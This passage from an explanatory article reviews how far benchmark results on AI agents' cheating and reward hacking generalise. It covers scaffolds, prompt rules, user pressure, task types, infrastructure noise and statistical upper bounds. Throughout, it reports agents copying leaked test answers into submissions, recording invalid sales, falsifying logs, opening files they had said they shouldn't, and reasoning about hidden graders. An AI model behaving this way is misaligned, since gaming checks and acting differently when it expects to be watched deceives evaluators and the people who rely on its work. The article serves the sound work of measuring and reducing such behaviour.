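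The scaffold can also change how often a model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of CheatBench's agent tasks with its developer's scaffold and in 96.6% with a general one. GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%. A ranking can therefore depend on the evaluator's choice of scaffold as well as the wording of the prompt.

A low cheating rate can also mean that an agent didn't find the shortcut. If one agent finds the planted clue in 20% of runs and uses it in half of those, its cheating rate is 10%. Another agent that always finds the clue but uses it in only 10% of runs has the same rate, though it is far less willing to cheat. Phan and colleagues therefore recorded both whether an agent found the clue and whether it used it. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer clues than newer models and were less likely to act on those they found.

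SpecBench showed the opposite pattern, with larger gaps for weaker models. The two results are compatible if SpecBench's gap mostly measures how well an agent can build a program and CheatBench measures whether it takes an answer it has found. Reporting both as "reward hacking" and comparing the numbers would be a mistake.

Phan and colleagues add that a low score on CheatBench shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat they planted, and it might cheat in other situations. Such a score is still better evidence than a clean pass in a sealed environment, because the agent could have cheated and the evaluator would have seen it.

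### Agents that expect hidden tests

An agent may behave well because it expects someone to check. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its models increasingly reason about how a task will be graded or monitored, even when the task doesn't mention it. The researchers call this "metagaming". In one evaluation, they gave a model an impossible coding task to see whether it would falsely claim success. The model reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would detect how it had got around the requirements.

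OpenAI tracked this reasoning during the training of its o3 model. In a set of tests of the model's honesty and obedience, the share of answers that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during training meant to improve its abilities. The broader reasoning about grading and oversight also increased in tests of ability. OpenAI has seen a similar rise in more recent training runs.

After later training in good behaviour, the share of runs with reasoning about the grader fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible coding task. In a test where the model could falsify a log, that share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model now acts well for the right reasons or has just stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

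An agent that writes a general solution because hidden tests might catch a lazy one has still written a general solution, so its motive makes no difference to the code quality that a hidden-test benchmark measures. The motive matters when the same agent works for a company that has only visible tests. If the agent was careful because it expected a hidden check, it may be less careful when it believes there is none.

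Suspecting a test doesn't always make an agent behave better, either. In CheatBench, agents that said they might be in a test of their honesty didn't cheat any less in those runs. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities, and it found a colleague's submitted designs. It wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy them, then opened the file in its next action.

Evaluators can try not to reveal that they will check. Gabor and colleagues, for example, didn't tell their agents about the held-back test cases. This removes one cue, but a model trained on text about hidden-test benchmarks may still expect them. Models seem to write about being checked much less often in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.01% of a sample of its internal Codex conversations, although that figure can't include suspicions the model didn't write down.

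## How far does a result from one prompt set carry?

A pass rate or a cheating rate describes what an agent did on one prompt set. The evaluator chose the rules, the tone of the user's messages, the kinds of task, the scaffold, and the time and memory available. Readers usually want to know how the agent would behave on their own work, where most of these will be different.

Several experiments have changed only one of these conditions. Most used models from early 2026 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current agents.

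### Adding a rule against cheating

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) plants shortcuts in data. The agent has to predict a value from a table of numbers, and it can check its score on a public test set without limit. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appear in both the training data and the public test set, so the agent can look up an entity's earlier values instead of learning a general pattern. This scores well on the public test set but fails on a hidden test set that contains only new entities.

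Seven agents attempted the tasks with two prompts. The standard prompt asked for the best score and banned any direct use of the test answers. The other added a validity rule that excluded gains from the planted shortcuts, which it named as leakage, duplication and entity overlap. Language-model judges found reward hacking in 60.2% of runs with the standard prompt and 54.0% with the validity rule.

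That average combines very different responses from individual models. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3, though the rise could be due to chance. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.4 would have concluded that the rule worked well. In some cases the rule changed what agents wrote but not whether they took the shortcut. In matched pairs of runs where the agent took the shortcut under both prompts, it openly questioned its own method in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it.

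These rates depend on a broad definition of reward hacking. The judges could count a submission if ordinary optimisation had led it to rely on the shortcut, even without any sign of intent. The standard prompt did not prohibit using the entity labels, so a reasonable data scientist might also have used them.

A rule had a much larger effect in *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks in which the agent's workspace contains the answers to the public test set. After each round, for up to 30 rounds, the user reports the public score and asks for a better one. Thirteen agents exploited the answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, or 30% (the paper's conclusion gives 462, which conflicts with its results).

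Chen and colleagues then tried three prompt wordings on three of the tasks, running each of four agents once per task and wording. Agents used the answers in all 12 runs with the default prompt. They did so in 9 of 12 runs when the prompt included a reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test, and in 1 of 12 when it included an explicit ban on using them for training, tuning or direct prediction.

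One task, locating characters in old Japanese texts, shows why the reminder's exact wording mattered. The reminder told agents not to treat the answers as training data. Claude Opus 4.6 reread the reminder and decided not to train on the answers, but copied them into its submission. It got a perfect public score and 0.01 on the hidden data.

The ban probably worked better than BaitBench's rule because it named a single, easily recognised action. BaitBench's agents had to judge for themselves whether a method relied on leakage. However, 12 runs is a very small sample. The Wilson interval for one case in 12 is about 1% to 35%, and it doesn't account for the added uncertainty from testing only three tasks.

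Prasad and colleagues ran an early experiment on a benchmark other than BaitBench. Agents cheated in two of three runs, and in none of three after the researchers added an instruction to log every experiment. BaitBench's standard prompt also contains a logging instruction, but its agents still cheated in most runs. Asking them to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it didn't help either.

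### Pressure from the user

AgentPressureBench also varied the tone of the user's messages, again with 12 runs at each level:

| Pressure | Example of the wording | Runs that cheated by round 5 | Average round of first cheating |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Low | "Nice improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.7 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.2 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.1 |
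| Very high | Swearing and insults | 5 of 12 | 12.2 |

The main experiment used the high pressure level, so the 403 cases come from agents whose user was shouting at them. A company whose staff write politely might see much less cheating, at least early on. If the runs were independent, a gap as large as the one between low and high pressure would arise by chance about one time in 25. Chance could easily explain the apparent drop at the highest level.

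The measured cheating rate also depends on the number of rounds, even with the same agents and prompts. At the default pressure, agents had cheated in nine of the 12 runs by round 5 and in all 12 by round 30.

### The kind of task

In BaitBench, the rate of reward hacking depended more on the type of task than on the validity rule. The judges found reward hacking in 82.5% of runs on the task with overlapping entities and in 72.5% on one whose training data contained near-copies of the test rows. The rate was only 16.3% on a task whose labels were coin flips, where the agent could do no better than guess. The overall rate of 57.1% is the average of these three and is more than 15 points away from each. Across all tasks, the rate also fell with more data, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000.

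The contrast was sharpest for Kimi K2.5, which never took the near-copy shortcut in 60 runs but used the overlapping entities in 32 of 58. It may not have been avoiding the near-copy shortcut, though. In the 30 near-copy runs with the validity rule, it logged no experiments, and the records don't show whether it gave up or its provider returned empty replies.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In the sales setting, for example, it is the last day of the quarter and the model can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In the two settings based on programming contests, one test has a wrong expected answer, so the model can pass every test only by giving that answer.

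Every model exploited the task in most of the eight settings, but the settings with the highest rates differed between models. Grok 4 had the highest average rate and the Claude models had the lowest. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

The more lasting result is that a remedy can work in one setting and not in another. Telling models not to use the particular exploit brought cheating close to zero in the sales setting but reduced it much less in the programming settings. Giving models more room to reason raised every model's average cheating rate, but each model cheated less in at least one setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that their instructions named the exact exploit. Someone deploying an agent won't know every exploit in advance and can't write a ban that specific, so these results probably overstate what a prompt would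 achieve in ordinary use.

### The scaffold

Dan and colleagues tested how much scores depend on the scaffold by running three open-weight models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with three scaffolds. The mini-swe-agent scaffold gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing, and have no such limit.

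| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of scaffold hardly affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower with Pi than with OpenCode. Scaffolds can also change token use without changing the score much. Kimi K3 used about 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with Pi.

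Dan and colleagues also divided up the variance, a measure of how much the individual passes and failures differ from one another:

| Source of variance | Share (%) |
|---|---:|
| Task | 31.7 |
| Model | 2.65 |
| Scaffold | 0.29 |
| Particular pairing of model and scaffold | 0.36 |
| Remainder | 65.0 |

Each combination attempted each task only once, so the remainder includes both chance and cases where a particular model has trouble with a particular task. By this measure, the choice of tasks matters about 100 times as much as the choice of scaffold.

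Scaffolds can still matter, because a large gap between two averages can explain very little of the variance in individual passes and failures. Inkling's scores with Pi and with OpenCode differ by 7.5 points, but in a comparison of those results alone, the choice of scaffold would account for only about 1.3% of the variance. The models also scored between 84% and 98%, which left the scaffolds little room to make a difference.

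Prasad and colleagues found that changing the scaffold had no clear effect on cheating rates. They moved two models from their developers' scaffolds to OpenCode and matched the runs by task, data and prompt. With the settings weighted equally, GPT-5.4's rate rose by 4.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by 4.2. Both intervals include zero, but GPT-5.4's extends to a rise of 13 points, so a moderate effect is possible. On CheatBench, a change of scaffold more than doubled one model's cheating rate, so an evaluator can't assume that the scaffold is unimportant for an untested model.

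### Memory, processors and luck

An agent runs programs, so its score also depends on the computer it uses. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of computing resources, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with each task's recommended resources strictly enforced.

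The gain had two causes. With strict limits, the system killed any container that briefly exceeded its memory allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the score showed no clear change because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra resources made the tasks easier. Agents could install large packages or run memory-intensive tests, and the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points.

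Resource limits can favour one approach over another. When a task involves fitting a statistical model, some agents begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages. Under tight limits, they run out of memory before writing any code, while an agent that implements the mathematics from scratch can succeed.

SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving them five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points sceptically unless the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench has since adopted the same method to set time, processor and memory limits in version 4.0. Epoch AI notes that infrastructure problems also limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini.

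Scores vary between runs even when the evaluator changes nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. A score based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked.

### Asking the same thing in another way

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how reliably models answer easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts form families of four close variants. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

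Some drop in scores was inevitable because a family gives a model many more chances to fail. The result is still informative because the same five models could solve every family when given several tries. They had the ability but used it inconsistently, which a single-try score doesn't show.

The 10-to-12-point drop shouldn't be applied to coding agents. Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, which makes inconsistency more likely. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the models answered in one turn without tools. A coding agent can run its program and correct mistakes, but its errors might also build up over many steps, so the drop for agents could be larger or smaller.

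### What no cheating in 200 runs rules out

Suppose an evaluator leaves shortcuts open, so that the result isn't guaranteed, runs an agent 200 times and sees no cheating. When the true cheating rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^200. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 1.5%

With any higher rate, the evaluator would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

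But evaluators often repeat a few prompts many times. Suppose the 200 runs are 20 repeats of 10 prompts, and the prompt alone decides whether the agent cheats. The 20 repeats then all give the same result, so the evaluator has only 10 independent observations:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

Up to about a quarter of prompts like these could make the agent cheat, and the evaluator might still have picked 10 that don't.

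Most cases probably fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how alike the repeats are with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per prompt, the design effect is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an approximate number of independent runs. For 20 repeats and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 200 runs are then worth about 42, and the upper bound is 6.9%. The table compares this design with one that spreads the same 200 runs over 50 prompts:

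| Correlation ρ | Upper bound, 10 prompts × 20 runs (%) | Upper bound, 50 prompts × 4 runs (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 25.9 | 5.8 |

Using more prompts never makes the bound worse and usually makes it much better. Two hundred independent prompts with one run each would give a bound of 1.5%, however strongly runs of the same prompt are correlated.

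The evaluator can't estimate ρ from these runs, because all 200 results are identical. The estimate has to come from a similar evaluation in which agents sometimes cheated. As a rough guess, one could set ρ to 0.32, because the task explained 32% of the variance in Dan and colleagues' study. The bound for 10 prompts would then be about 10%. But the 32% describes success at solving tasks, and cheating may depend on the prompt more or less strongly.

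The sales setting in the eight-setting study is a real extreme case, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran the same prompt 100 times for each result. If a model never cheated in those runs, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 3% for that prompt. For sales prompts in general, the 100 runs could count as a single observation, which would raise the upper bound to 95%.

The same problem affects small rates on current leaderboards, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. If the scenario alone decided whether the model cheated, even a record of no cheating across the tracker's 25 scenarios would give an upper bound of about 11%. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that the target should be very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheated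 on 1.5% of 100 daily opportunities would do so about ten times a week.

### Prompts of a kind nobody sampled

All these bounds apply only to future prompts from the same population as the tested ones. If every tested prompt asked for a bug fix in a Python project, 10,000 clean runs would give a very tight bound for Python bug fixes and none for machine-learning experiments. No choice of ρ can correct for this, because the correlation describes only differences among the sampled prompts.

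Kimi's results on BaitBench show how badly such an extrapolation can fail. Its 60 near-copy runs showed no cheating, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% on the cheating rate if the runs are treated as independent. On the task with overlapping entities, the cheating rate was 55%. Both tasks involved predicting numbers from a table, with the same scaffold and almost the same instructions.

An evaluator can still argue that a result applies to a new kind of task, but needs evidence about why the agent behaved as it did. For example, if an agent avoided a shortcut because an instruction named it, there is little reason to expect the same behavior without such an instruction. If it avoided many different shortcuts without being told to, there is more reason to expect restraint on other tasks, though the formulas above can't quantify this.

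### A better design

An evaluator with 200 runs available could use five types of task, such as bug fixes, new features, performance work, data analysis and system administration. Ten tasks of each type, with two wordings of each task and two scaffolds, make 200 combinations, enough for one run each. If more runs are available, the evaluator should also vary the pressure and the stated rules. The shortcuts should differ between task types as well.

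Running the same tasks under every condition makes comparisons more precise. BaitBench did this for its validity rule. In 552 matched pairs of runs, 55 changed from cheating to not cheating when the rule was added, 27 changed the other way, and 470 stayed the same. Confidence intervals should also treat repeats and variants of a task as a group. Prasad and colleagues did this by resampling whole datasets instead of individual runs.

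Evaluators should hold back some task types until the end. They can use the other types to settle the wording, the rules and any remedy for cheating, then run the held-back types once. This would show whether a remedy works outside the tasks used to develop it. Like any test set, the held-back types become less useful for this with repeated use.

Five task types are still very few. If the task type alone determines whether an agent cheats, and the agent cheats on none of the five, the upper bound on the share of task types where it cheats is 45%. Even that bound assumes the evaluator picked the five at random, which nobody does. Adding a sixth type is therefore usually more useful than running the first five again.

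Benchmark reports should list results separately for each task type, wording and scaffold, along with the exact prompts and resource limits. Someone who wants to use the agent for data analysis can then look up its pass rate on that work, or see that nobody measured it.
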